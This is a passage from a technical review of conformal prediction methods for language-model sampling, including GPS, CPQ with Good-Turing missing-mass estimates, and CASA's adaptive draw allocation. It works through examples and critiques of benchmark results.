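Shahrokhi and colleagues used five datasets, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), MBPP (short Python exercises), DS-1000 (data-science code) and TriviaQA. The models were Phi-2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2023 or 2024. Across 100 trials, they measured the abstention rate, the coverage without abstentions, the number of draws and the size of the sets. All four matter because a method can reduce its draws and set sizes by abstaining more.

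The main method compared with GPS was Conformal Language Modeling, which has a stricter guarantee. To account for this, Shahrokhi and colleagues ran GPS at a smaller alpha than the one listed with each result, which requires more draws or more abstentions.

The clearest difference appeared on MATH with GPT-4o mini, where Conformal Language Modeling abstains on every problem until alpha reaches 0.2. For only about 85% of the problems do 25 draws contain at least one correct answer, so the method cannot meet any alpha below about 0.15. The binomial test adds a margin. With 500 test problems, for instance, a 15% failure rate passes only if alpha is at least about 0.18.

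GPS can still return answers at alpha = 0.1 because it can abstain on individual problems, and abstentions count toward the 90% target. The ceiling still applies, so at most 85% of problems can get a correct answer within 25 draws. Misses may not exceed 10%, so the predictor must make GPS abstain on at least a third of the remaining 15%. At alpha = 0.05, the minimum rises to two thirds.

GSM8K leaves much less room for such a difference. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that models with 7 to 20 billion parameters answered 85% to 95% of its problems correctly by majority vote over five draws. If GPT-4o mini does about as well with a single draw, a 90% target needs one or two draws for most problems, so the choice of method can't save many draws.

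GPS did worse than its competitors on MBPP, where it had only 150 training examples. For comparison, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their programming probes on 458 problems. With a weak predictor, GPS behaves much like drawing a fixed number of samples for every prompt, and the labelled prompts used to train the predictor could have been used for calibration instead.

GPS also compared unfavorably on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B at alpha = 0.25. A plausible explanation is that trivia answers are short, so an answer's probability is a good indicator of whether it is right. GPS doesn't use this information, while a likelihood-based stopping rule does.

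With Gemma 2 27B on MATH, every method abstained on every problem. GPS does this only if the corrected count exceeds the cap even for the problems with the highest predicted p. Under the algorithm, that happens only when more than a fraction alpha of the calibration problems failed on every draw despite a predicted count at or near the minimum. The predictor therefore seems to have done little to separate the problems Gemma could solve from the rest.

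When GPS abstains often, the published figures for its coverage without abstentions are inconsistent with the other figures. Subtracting the abstention rate from the total coverage is a safer way to find the share of problems with an admissible answer. The appendix headings for set size and number of draws also appear to be swapped.

### Should abstention count as coverage?

Conformal Language Modeling and *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025), a later method that uses a fixed number of draws, both abstain either on a whole task or not at all. *SAFER* looks for the smallest number of draws whose miss rate, with a margin for sampling error, is at most alpha. If even M draws are not enough, it abstains from the task. Otherwise it draws that number of answers for every prompt and filters them, with a separate error allowance for the filter.

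Selective abstention can be much more useful than this. In the three-group population, 25 draws reach at most 93.9% coverage, so at alpha = 0.05 an all-or-nothing method abstains on every prompt. GPS with perfect predictions would answer 90% of prompts. It would average 6 draws over all prompts and return an admissible answer for 87% of them. It would also flag the hardest tenth before making any draws on them, so users would know that those prompts need a person or a better model.

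But the guarantee says very little by itself, since a system that always abstains has 100% coverage. Let a be the abstention rate. Misses make up at most alpha of all prompts, and they all fall among the answered ones, so

coverage among answered prompts ≥ 1 - alpha/(1 - a).

At alpha = 0.1, this is 87.5% when the system abstains on a fifth of prompts, 80% when it abstains on half, and 0% when it abstains on nine tenths.

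Random noise in the decision to abstain can even help a system meet the target. On the MATH problems, 25 draws succeed 85% of the time. Suppose a system abstains on a random third of the problems and makes 25 draws for each of the others. It returns a correct answer for only 57% of problems, but its formal coverage is 90% because abstentions count as covered. A system that made 25 draws for every problem would return a correct answer 85% of the time and miss the same target.

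*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* reports a small pilot with a Qwen3.5-35B model and 30 test questions from each of three datasets. Its method can warn that the right answer might be missing from a set. Coverage was 97.8% when a correct warning counted as a success and 68.9% when it didn't. The method gave this warning for 82% of the sets, and only 36% of the warnings were right. The answer was missing for 31% of the questions, so warnings given at random would have been right almost as often.

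In that pilot the user received the sampled answers along with the warning, whereas GPS returns nothing when it abstains, so the user can miss out on a useful set. GPS abstains on a prompt with a predicted p of 0.05, but if the prediction is correct, 25 draws would contain an admissible answer 72% of the time. A developer could make the 25 draws anyway and label the set as falling short of the target. The formal guarantee would be unchanged, but the system would no longer skip model calls on the prompts that use the most of them.

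Methods that abstain differ in which prompts the error rate covers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* describes a method that bounds the joint probability of answering and being wrong, so abstentions count as non-errors, as they do in GPS. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the error rate among the answers given, so abstaining more often does not by itself lower the rate. Its system returns a single answer instead of a set, but the same standard makes sense for sets. If GPS abstains on 400 of 1,000 prompts at alpha = 0.1, it may miss on 100 of the other 600, or one in six, while the stricter standard would allow 60 misses.

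A system can also exploit the stricter standard by answering only the easiest prompts. Under either definition, the abstention rate must be reported alongside coverage. For a user who can't do anything with an abstention, the relevant figure is the share of all prompts that get an admissible answer.

The value of abstaining depends on what happens to the question afterwards. The matchability paper also tested handing questions over to another model, Phi-4, whose sets covered 70.6% of questions, versus 62.3% for the original models. Handing over half of the questions, chosen by a learned risk score, raised coverage to 67.4%, less than sending every question to Phi-4. Perfect knowledge of which questions to hand over would have raised coverage to about 76%. One difficulty was that Phi-4's sets missed the right answer on 5.6% of questions that the original models had covered.

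Lugoloobi and colleagues had more success by choosing a model for each prompt before any sampling. They trained a probe for each of five model configurations and picked the configuration with the best balance between predicted success and cost. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of the best configuration at about 70% lower cost. A developer could similarly use a GPS predictor to send prompts that are too hard for a cheap model to a stronger one, but the conformal correction would then have to cover the whole procedure, including the choice of model.

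## Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle: stopping when another draw would add little

In the methods described so far, the developer chooses a coverage target and the number of model calls follows from it. Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ), a method from Noorani and colleagues, lets a developer with a fixed budget set both the tolerated miss rate, alpha, and the average number of draws per prompt, B. It is designed to make the prediction sets as informative as possible within those limits. A "query oracle" is a model that returns one sampled answer at a time without its probabilities, so CPQ works with providers that return only text.

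### The label "everything else"

If B draws per prompt can't produce enough admissible answers to meet the coverage target, CPQ meets it by adding a label called "everything else" to some sets. The label stands for all the answers the model has not produced for that prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a set might contain Sydney, Melbourne and "everything else", and it would count as covering Canberra because the model had not produced that answer.

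The label is a form of abstention. Generative Prediction Sets abstains on a prompt before making any draws, while CPQ decides after seeing the draws. It aims to minimise the average of

penalty × (1 if the set includes "everything else", otherwise 0) + (number of sampled answers in the set),

subject to coverage of at least 1 - alpha and an average of at most B draws. The penalty is large, so a set of eight sampled answers counts as better than a set of one answer plus "everything else". This suits a user who can check eight candidates, but perhaps not one who would prefer a short list with a warning.

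Noorani and colleagues split the problem into how many draws to make for each prompt and which answers to return. They optimize each part separately, so the combination may not be the best overall.

### Missing mass and the equal-gain rule

Missing mass is the total probability of the answers not yet seen among the draws. An answer that the model gives with probability q is still unseen after t draws with probability (1 - q)^t. The average missing mass is therefore

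the sum over all answers of q × (1 - q)^t.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The missing mass starts at 1 and falls to 0.62 after one draw, 0.40 after two and 0.27 after three, so the successive reductions are 0.38, 0.22 and 0.13. Returns always diminish like this because, after t draws, the next draw reduces the missing mass by the sum of q² × (1 - q)^t over the answers' probabilities q, and no term in that sum grows with t.

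If the model's answers had the same distribution as the true answers, the missing mass would be the chance that the draws don't include the true answer. Under this assumption, Noorani and colleagues prove that a policy minimises the average missing mass for a given budget by sampling each prompt until the gain from one more draw falls to a level that is the same for every prompt.

The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose a developer has 12 draws to divide between two prompts. For the first, the model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. For the second, it has ten equally likely answers. If each prompt gets six draws, the missing masses are 5% and 53%, an average of 29%. The sixth draw on the first prompt reduced its missing mass by only 0.6 percentage points, while a seventh on the second would reduce its missing mass by 5.3, so moving a draw from the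 first to the second lowers the average. The best division is two draws for the first prompt and ten for the second, which brings the average down to 22%.

The following table shows the rule applied to prompts with different numbers of equally likely answers. Sampling stops when the next draw would gain less than 0.02.

| Equally likely answers | Draws | Missing mass left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
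| 2 | 5 | 3% |
| 5 | 11 | 9% |
| 10 | 16 | 19% |
| 20 | 18 | 40% |
| 40 | 9 | 80% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |

As the number of equally likely answers grows, the ideal policy makes more draws at first and then fewer. With 100 such answers, the first draw would find only 1% of the probability, so the policy makes no draws. A likelihood-based stopping rule, as in Conformal Language Modeling, would tend to keep sampling until it reached the cap.

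The row with 20 answers shows a drawback of solving the two parts separately. That prompt gets the most draws, 18, yet 40% of the probability is still unseen. If its set ends up including "everything else" anyway, those draws could have been more useful on another prompt.

### Estimating the gain from repeated answers

A developer doesn't know these probabilities, but can estimate the missing mass by counting how often answers repeat. If many answers have appeared only once, there are probably more that haven't appeared at all. The standard estimate is named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, to whom the underlying idea is attributed. Let N1 be the number of different answers seen exactly once in t draws, and N2 the number seen exactly twice. Noorani and colleagues use the Good-Turing estimate for the missing mass and derive a new one for the size of its next fall:

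missing mass ≈ N1 / t

next fall ≈ 2 × N2 / t².

Suppose ten draws yield five different answers, which appear 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Then N1 = 3 and N2 = 1, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10 = 0.3 and the estimated fall is 2/100 = 0.02. One more draw should reduce the missing mass from about 30% to about 28%.

Both formulas come from the binomial distribution. An answer with probability q appears exactly once in t draws with probability t × q × (1 - q)^(t-1). Summing this over all answers and dividing by t gives the average missing mass after t - 1 draws. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, also uses this relation. The missing-mass estimate is therefore one draw behind, and after the first draw it always equals 1. The second formula, 2 × N2 / (t × (t - 1)), is an unbiased estimate of the fall due to draw t - 1. Noorani and colleagues simplify its denominator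 to t², which changes the estimate in the example only from 0.022 to 0.02.

With so few draws, the estimates are noisy, and changing a single draw can determine whether sampling stops or continues. If one of the three answers seen once had instead matched the answer seen twice, the counts would be 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the estimated gain would be zero. If it had matched one of the other two answers seen once, the counts would be 5, 2, 2 and 1, and the estimated gain would be 0.04.

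*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known limit on the error of the missing-mass estimate. With probability at least 1 - gamma, the error after t draws is at most

1/t + 2.42 × √(ln(4/gamma) / t).

For ten draws and gamma = 0.05, the bound is 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability estimate can't be off by more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 2,600 draws. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst-case bound. Noorani and colleagues ran simulations with 100 possible answers, using a uniform distribution and one in which the probabilities fell geometrically. Their estimate of the gain followed the true value and varied much less than the difference between successive Good-Turing estimates. They acknowledge that estimation is harder with very few draws.

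A stopping rule makes the noise more of a problem, because it ends sampling the first time the estimated gain falls below the threshold, which may happen by chance. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns of such early stopping in a different setting, deciding how many times to rerun a clustering algorithm from new random starting points, and therefore combines the estimate with other quantities.

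### The stopping rule

CPQ should stop sampling a prompt as soon as

2 × N2 / t² ≤ the gain threshold.

The paper states this inequality backwards. It expresses the fall in missing mass as a negative number and has the algorithm stop when that number is at or below a negative threshold. Taken literally, this rule would end sampling when another draw looked valuable. The theorem and the explanation in the text support the version above.

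The developer chooses the threshold on one part of the calibration data, by trying a range of values and picking one that keeps the average number of draws at or below B. New prompts may average slightly more or fewer draws, and a single prompt can use far more than B. The threshold still limits the draws for each prompt, because after t draws at most t/2 different answers can have appeared exactly twice, so the estimated gain is never above 1/t. A threshold of 0.02, for example, stops every prompt by draw 50.

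### When no answer has appeared exactly twice

The rule breaks down when N2 is zero, because the estimated gain is then zero whatever the prompt.

| Draws so far | Estimated missing mass | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 0 |
| Two answers, both the same | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three answers, all the same | 0 | 0 |
| Three answers, all different | 1 | 0 |

After one draw, no answer can have appeared twice, so the rule as stated would stop every prompt immediately. The experiments averaged between 7 and 40 draws, so the implementation must differ from the stated rule, perhaps by requiring a minimum number of draws. The paper doesn't describe a minimum or any other treatment of N2 = 0. Anyone reusing the method should check what the released code does.

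The second row can't describe the prompt correctly, since one more draw can't find half of the probability when none is missing. The last two rows have the same estimated gain but mean very different things. Three identical answers suggest that little is left to find. Three different answers could mean that the model has thousands of possible answers, in which case stopping is right, or only a handful. With five equally likely answers, the fourth draw reduces the missing mass by an average of 10 percentage points, yet the first three draws all differ 48% of the time.

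A minimum number of draws helps only partly. With ten equally likely answers, the first five draws are all different 30% of the time, although a sixth would gain 5.9 points. A developer could also continue whenever N1/t is close to 1, up to a cap, but this would use draws on prompts with thousands of possible answers. Either fix preserves coverage if the developer chooses it in advance and applies it to both calibration and new prompts. The fix then affects only how well CPQ uses its budget.

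### "Everything else" as a last resort

Once sampling ends, CPQ gives each candidate a score and keeps those at or below a calibrated threshold:

- For a sampled answer, the score is 1 minus its estimated probability.
- For "everything else", the score is 2 minus the estimated missing mass.

Sampled answers therefore score between 0 and 1, and "everything else" scores between 1 and 2. Noorani and colleagues prove that scores of this form are optimal when the penalty for that label is large and the probabilities are exact.

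In the example with counts 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the missing mass is 0.3, and the remaining 0.7 is divided among the sampled answers in proportion to their counts. The two most common answers get probabilities of 0.35 and 0.14, and the three answers seen once get 0.07 each, so the scores are 0.65, 0.86 and 0.93. "Everything else" scores 1.7. A threshold of 0.9 keeps the two most common answers, 1.5 keeps all five, and 1.75 adds "everything else".

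(The paper also gives a Good-Turing formula for the probability of an answer seen r times, which multiplies (r + 1)/t by the ratio of N(r+1) to N(r), the numbers of answers seen r + 1 and r times. It works badly here. No answer appeared six times, so the most common answer would get a probability of zero. The experiments used rescaled frequencies, as in the example.)

Calibration uses standard split conformal prediction on prompts that the developer did not use to choose the gain threshold. For each prompt, the developer records the score of the correct answer if the model sampled it, and the score of "everything else" if not.

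With 99 calibration prompts and an 80% target, the threshold is the 80th smallest score. If the draws included the correct answer for 85 prompts, the threshold is at most 1, and "everything else" is normally unnecessary. If the draws included the correct answer for only 70 prompts, the threshold is the tenth smallest of the other 29 scores. Each prediction set then keeps all its sampled answers, and the sets for prompts with a high missing mass also include "everything else".

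The fixed-count method of Su and colleagues gives all 29 of those prompts an infinite score, so in the second case every set would have to allow for any answer. CPQ gives them finite scores, so it can add the "everything else" label to some prompts and not others. It can therefore formally meet any coverage target, even one above the ceiling set by the draws. The guarantee is marginal, and a set counts as covering the answer if it contains either the correct answer or "everything else".

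How often CPQ needs the label depends on how well the missing mass identifies failures, the prompts whose draws omit the correct answer. Suppose the draws include the correct answer for 70% of prompts and the target is 80%. If the missing mass identified failures perfectly, CPQ would need the label on only 10% of prompts. If the missing mass were unrelated to failure, CPQ would need the label on a third of all prompts.

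### Common answers that are wrong

An answer can be common in the model's output and still be wrong. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten draws, the estimated missing mass is zero, even though the correct answer never appeared. More draws would probably give Sydney again. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the model's answers follow the true distribution.

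Calibration restores coverage but may make the sets uninformative. Every calibration prompt of the Sydney kind has the highest possible score, 2. If such prompts make up clearly more than a share alpha of the calibration set, the threshold is 2 and every prediction set includes "everything else", even for prompts the model answers well.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* notes, when comparing its approach with CPQ, that the probability of unseen answers does not necessarily indicate whether the reference answer is missing from the draws.

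### Testing the two parts separately

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ on three tasks with short answers. In one, Geometric Shapes, the model must name the shape described by a list of drawing commands. In another, Date Understanding, it must work out dates. Both were originally multiple choice, but the researchers removed the options. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly after normalisation.

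| Task | Model | Prompts | Average draws (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Shapes | Llama 3 8B | 250 | 30 |
| GSM8K | Mixtral 8x7B | 300 | 7 |
| Date Understanding | Llama 3 8B | 250 | 20 |

The experiments used half of the prompts for calibration and half for testing, and the results are averages over 50 random splits. With at most 150 calibration prompts, the threshold for a 95% target depends on a few of the hardest ones.

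The paper compared three versions of the method to separate the effects of CPQ's stopping rule and its scores. The first made the same number of draws for every prompt and used a simpler calibration, in which one threshold determined both when to include "everything else" and how many sampled answers to keep. The second replaced the fixed number of draws with CPQ's stopping rule, and the third added CPQ's scores. The full method used "everything else" least often on all three tasks. The reductions were largest when the budget was tight. With a generous budget, a fixed number of draws already found most of the correct answers the model could produce, so adaptive sampling helped less.

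A further test with GPT-4o on SimpleQA shows the size of each effect. The table gives the share of sets that included "everything else".

| Coverage target | Fixed count | Adaptive count | Adaptive count with CPQ's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 11% | 4% |
| 65% | 19% | 16% | 11% |
| 70% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| 80% | 48% | 41% | 40% |

At a 60% target, the scores account for more of the improvement than the stopping rule does. At 80%, the stopping rule accounts for nearly all of it, but the standard deviations at that target are about ten percentage points, larger than the improvement.

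Using the "everything else" label less often makes the lists longer. At the 60% target, the average set held 0.85 sampled answers with the fixed count and 3.47 with the full method. At 80%, the full method's average fell to 1.70, which is surprising because a higher threshold can only add answers to a given set of draws. An earlier version of the paper by Noorani and colleagues offers a likely explanation. It describes CPQ as removing the sampled answers from sets that include "everything else", since the label already covers the rest, so a user would see no candidates for those prompts. The published scores don't do this, but it would fit the reported sizes.

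### Comparison at the same budget

Noorani and colleagues also compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling, which stops when a calibrated confidence score is high enough, and SCOPE-Gen, which samples first and filters afterwards. Neither has a setting for the average number of draws, so the researchers measured how many draws each baseline used and tuned CPQ to match.

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of sets that include "everything else". The second is the share that contain the correct answer and do not include that label, calculated by subtracting the first figure from the reported coverage.

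| Task and target | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Shapes, 60% | 40% / 18% | 38% / 30% | 7% / 54% |
| GSM8K, 95% | 70% / 23% | 61% / 32% | 16% / 79% |
| Date Understanding, 70% | 32% / 36% | 51% / 27% | 25% / 46% |

These large differences depend on the target. On GSM8K, CPQ never used the label at a 90% target, and SCOPE-Gen used it in 10% of sets. At a 97% target, CPQ used it in 48% of sets and SCOPE-Gen in 56%. On Geometric Shapes at 90%, CPQ used it in 76% of sets and Conformal Language Modeling in 77%. For these additional targets, CPQ had the same budget as the baseline with the smaller one.

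CPQ didn't always use the label least. On Date Understanding, Conformal Language Modeling used it less often at targets of 80% (41% of sets against CPQ's 47%) and 90% (63% against 72%). But it missed both targets, with coverage of 72% and 84%, while CPQ met them.

### How the researchers adapted the baselines

Neither baseline was designed to use the label "everything else". If no setting passes its test, Conformal Language Modeling abstains on the whole task, and SCOPE-Gen rejects the calibration. Noorani and colleagues added the label to both methods' possible outputs and otherwise left their procedures unchanged. They don't explain how the adapted versions decide which prompts get the label. CPQ was built to minimise use of the label, so the comparison favours CPQ.

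Some of the results suggest the adaptation worked poorly. On GSM8K at an 80% target, Conformal Language Modeling included the label in 48% of sets. CPQ met essentially the same target with no more draws and without ever using the label, so a shortage of draws can't explain why Conformal Language Modeling included it so often.

The coverage results are also odd. Conformal Language Modeling's average coverage never fell below the target in the original experiments by Quach and colleagues, but it fell short in 13 of the 15 comparisons here, by as much as eight percentage points. Its guarantee is stricter than CPQ's and should usually lead to coverage above the target. SCOPE-Gen exceeded its coverage targets by 5 to 10 points on Geometric Shapes and Date Understanding, which probably explains some of its heavier use of the label.

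The comparison is good evidence that estimating the missing mass helps decide where the label belongs, but weaker evidence that CPQ uses draws better than the original baselines do. The tables don't list the matched budgets, so we can't tell from them how many draws each method would need to return the same share of correct answers.

### Grouping answers by meaning

All of CPQ's estimates depend on counting repeats, so the system has to recognise when two texts give the same answer. Suppose two of the answers that appeared only once in the ten-draw example are paraphrases of each other. Grouping them changes the counts from 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 to 5, 2, 2 and 1, which lowers the estimated missing mass from 0.3 to 0.1 and doubles the estimated gain to 0.04. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the same estimator to judge how much its samplers have yet to find, and also warns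 that ungrouped paraphrases inflate the estimated missing mass.

Noorani and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to compare answers in pairs and judge whether each implied the other. Two answers matched if one implied the other and the model found no contradiction in the reverse direction. A new answer joined the first group in which it matched any member. This can merge answers that disagree and make the missing mass look too small. For example, "in 1994" and "in 1996" both imply "in the 1990s", so all three could be grouped together if "in the 1990s" came first.

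The comparisons also take model calls. If 30 draws are all different, there are 435 pairs, and checking each in both directions takes 870 calls. These calls have one-word outputs, and a smaller model can handle them, but the budget B doesn't include them. CPQ also has to update the groups after each draw before it can decide whether to continue.

The choice of grouping method made little difference on TriviaQA. Noorani and colleagues compared the default with a smaller model trained to judge implication and two methods based on numerical representations of the text. Across the four methods, "everything else" appeared in 42% to 44% of sets at an 80% coverage target and in 8% to 10% at a 60% target.

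Trivia answers are short and usually easy to match, but two chest X-ray reports rarely agree on every detail, so a strict grouping method might place each report in its own group. The estimated missing mass would then be 1 and the estimated gain zero for every prompt, which would give CPQ no information about which prompts need more draws. Numerical outputs have a similar problem, because two draws are almost never equal. *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the same marginal-gain principle to such outputs by measuring how close the draws are to possible answers.

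## CASA: dividing an average budget between easy and hard inputs

CASA (Conformal Adaptive Sample Allocation) keeps to a fixed average number of draws, like Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle, but sets how many each input gets before making any. Zheng and Zhu released it in October 2026, with a comparison of adaptive and fixed counts at the same average budget. Most of their experiments predict numerical outputs, such as a taxi's future position. They also tested it on answers of a word or short phrase, but haven't shown that it works for longer text.

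### Balls around the draws

CASA builds on a fixed-count method called probabilistic conformal prediction. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*, designed it for models that generate random predictions of one or more numbers:

1. For each calibration input, make K draws and record the distance from the true value to the nearest draw.
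2. Sort these distances and take the one at rank ceil((n+1)(1 - alpha)) as the radius.
3. For a new input, make K draws and place a ball of that radius around each. The prediction set is everything inside the balls.

The balls are circles on a map and intervals on a number line. The set contains the true value exactly when the nearest draw is within the radius of it, so the usual ranking argument gives a marginal guarantee.

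The set can consist of separate pieces. When Wang and colleagues predicted where New York taxi passengers would get out, the set covered downtown Manhattan and two airports but not everything in between. But they made 1,000 draws per trip. They made 40 even when predicting a single number, because the sets grow as the number of draws, K, shrinks.

Unlike with text, a large enough radius can always include the true value, so drawing too few samples makes the sets larger instead of lowering coverage.

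### What a missed cluster costs

Suppose half of all taxis are on a straight road and half are approaching a junction with two equally likely exits. On the straight road, a taxi's later position is always within 10 metres of one known spot. For a taxi approaching the junction, it is always within 10 metres of one of two spots 420 metres apart. The model samples from exactly this distribution, and the coverage target is 90%.

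With two draws per taxi, a radius of 20 metres always covers the straight-road taxis. At the junction, both draws take the wrong exit a quarter of the time, and the nearest one is then at least 400 metres from the true position. The 20-metre radius therefore covers 75% of taxis at the junction and 87.5% overall. That is below the target, and no radius between 20 and 400 metres covers more, so the radius has to be at least 400 metres. All inputs share this radius, so even a taxi on the straight road gets a set of at least half a square kilometre.

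Moving one draw from each straight-road taxi to a junction taxi leaves the straight-road taxi with one draw and the junction taxi with three. With the small radius, coverage at the junction rises to 87.5%, and overall coverage to 93.75%. The average set now measures at most about 2,500 square metres, 200 times smaller than before. A fixed count would need three draws for every taxi to achieve the same radius.

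### How CASA chooses the counts

CASA splits the labelled data in two, using one part to learn the counts and the other to calibrate the radius.

**Estimating coverage and size.** For each input in the first part, the developer makes a pool of N draws, usually 100. If H of them are within the radius of the true value, the chance that a random selection of k draws covers it is

1 - C(N - H, k)/C(N, k).

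This is the same formula that estimated coverage for every K from one batch of text samples. With N = 100 and H = 30, two draws cover the true value 51% of the time, five draws 84% and eight draws 95%. Applying the formula to every other possible value and adding up the results gives the expected size of the set. For a new input, CASA averages the estimates from the 60 most similar inputs. It repeats the planning for a range of radii and keeps the radius that gives the smallest estimated sets.

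**Choosing counts.** The aim is to minimise average set size while meeting the coverage target and keeping the average number of draws at or below B. Each input gets the count k with the lowest value of

size - mu × coverage + lambda × k.

The multiplier mu sets how much additional set size is worth accepting for more coverage, and the multiplier lambda sets how much a draw must reduce set size to be worth making.

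In the taxi example, let one circle have an area of 1, and treat circles around the same exit as overlapping completely. With mu = 10, the draws at a junction are worth the following.

| Draw | Coverage gained | Value of that coverage | Area added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 points | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 25 points | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Third | 12.5 points | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fourth | 6.25 points | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

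If lambda is 0.7, the junction gets three draws, because a fourth would gain less than 0.7. A straight-road taxi gets one draw, since a second would add no coverage. CASA would raise mu if average coverage were too low, and lambda if the average count were too high.

The inputs share one budget, so a draw given to one is no longer available to the others, and their counts have to be chosen together. With 5,000 inputs and ten possible counts for each, this optimization has 50,000 variables. Once two Lagrange multipliers are fixed, each input's best count depends only on its own estimates, so the search is only over the two multipliers. Zheng and Zhu prove that this gives the same optimum. It took 0.17 seconds for 5,000 inputs, compared with 11 seconds for a standard solver.

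To calibrate, the developer fixes the counting rule, draws new samples for the second part of the data and calculates the radius as in probabilistic conformal prediction. The marginal guarantee comes entirely from this step, so bad estimates earlier make the sets larger but don't invalidate it.

Generating the pool of draws takes much more computation than the optimization, and the budget B doesn't include it. The synthetic experiments used 100 draws for each of 500 inputs, or 50,000 in total. On a task where CASA could match the fixed count's set size with about 25% fewer draws, it would save roughly 1.25 draws per input at an average of five. It would then take about 40,000 new inputs to save as many draws as the pool required.

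### The theorem on separated clusters

The taxi example is a case of a general theorem. It assumes that all true values and all draws fall within small balls of radius epsilon, and that the gaps between these balls are at least R times as wide as the balls themselves. The model may give the clusters the wrong probabilities. The theorem applies when a fixed count of B can't reach the target with a small radius but some other division of the same budget can. In d dimensions, it then states that

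average size with adaptive counts / average size with a fixed count ≤ B / R^d.

In the example, the clusters are 20 metres wide and the gap is 400 metres, so R = 20. With B = 2 and d = 2, the bound is 2/20² = 1/200, the 200-fold reduction calculated above. But if the gaps are only twice as wide as the clusters and B is 5, the bound is 5/2² = 5/4, which doesn't guarantee any reduction.

In *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity*, Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2024) present CP², a method that keeps the fixed count but gives each input its own radius. They argue that a shared radius is too large where outcomes vary little and too small where they vary a lot. CP² makes a second batch of draws for each input and scales the radius according to how far these are from the first batch.

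An individual radius for each input would keep the circles small on the straight road, but not at the junction. Suppose every type of input must reach 90% coverage and the fixed count is three draws. At the junction, the small radius then covers only 87.5%, so even the best possible radius there is at least 400 metres. Four draws at the junction and one on the straight road would give both types at least 90% coverage with the small radius, for an average of 2.5 draws. Zheng and Zhu prove a similar bound for a fixed count that uses the ideal radius for every input.

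Adaptive counts help much less when there are no gaps. If the outcomes for each input are spread evenly over a single interval and every input has its ideal radius, the best policy sets the number of draws in proportion to the square root of the interval's length. If half the inputs have intervals four times as long as the rest, and the average is ten draws per input, the formula predicts that adapting the counts reduces set size by only about 1%.

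### Results on synthetic tasks

The synthetic experiments used nine tasks in which the spread or number of clusters changes with the input. A small neural network generated the draws. CASA used 500 labelled examples to choose counts and 500 to calibrate, while the fixed-count method calibrated on all 1,000. Each task had 100 runs with a 90% coverage target.

At an average of five draws per input, CASA's sets were about 12% smaller than with a fixed count. Choosing counts at random between two and eight made the sets 6% larger than with the fixed count, so the improvement came from matching counts to inputs.

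Zheng and Zhu also divided the inputs into ten groups and measured how far each group's coverage was from 90%. The average gap fell from 8.9 to 7.8 percentage points, which is still large. For example, the gap would be 7.8 points if half the inputs had 97.8% coverage and the other half had 82.2%. They report the average gap but not each group's coverage, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was on the difficult inputs.

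They then added CASA's counts to three other methods, CP², RCP and CP4Gen. RCP, from *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (2025), learns from labelled data how the radius should vary. CP4Gen, from *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026), groups the draws into clusters and fits a shape to each.

The table shows the change in set size on three tasks. In the first, only a fifth of inputs have several clusters. In the second, the clusters move apart as the input increases. In the third, half the inputs have a narrow range of outcomes and the other half a wide one. The figures in brackets are the average coverage gaps, in percentage points, before and after adding CASA's counts.

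| Method | Rare clusters | Emerging clusters | Narrow and wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic conformal prediction | -12.0% (14.6 to 12.9) | -54.9% (10.0 to 7.4) | -10.2% (9.6 to 9.3) |
| CP² | -11.5% (1.6 to 2.3) | -16.2% (2.9 to 3.9) | -7.6% (1.5 to 2.1) |
| RCP | -7.2% (3.2 to 2.3) | -11.9% (3.9 to 2.5) | -5.1% (3.2 to 2.4) |
| CP4Gen | -13.0% (14.3 to 13.2) | +1.5% (4.8 to 4.9) | +2.3% (5.3 to 5.5) |

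Adaptive counts did not help CP4Gen on two of the three tasks. With CP², they made the sets smaller but the coverage less even. CP² and RCP had much more even coverage than CASA with a shared radius, so a developer who cares mainly about even coverage should adapt the radius first.

### Porto taxis

The largest reduction on real data came from taxi routes. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Taxi Service Trajectory* (2015) contains 1.7 million trips by the 442 taxis in Porto, Portugal, with a GPS position every 15 seconds. The task was to predict where a taxi would be 300 metres further along its route, given its current position and recent movement. Setting the target by distance instead of time removes the effect of speed, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about which way the taxi will turn.

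The model generated each draw by picking one of the 20 most similar moments in past trips, looking up where that taxi had gone next and adding a few metres of noise. Zheng and Zhu used 2,000 trips to choose counts, 2,000 to calibrate and 3,000 to test, and repeated this for ten random splits.

| Average budget | Reduction in set area |
|---|---|
| 3 draws | 32% |
| 5 draws | 37% |
| 10 draws | 12% |

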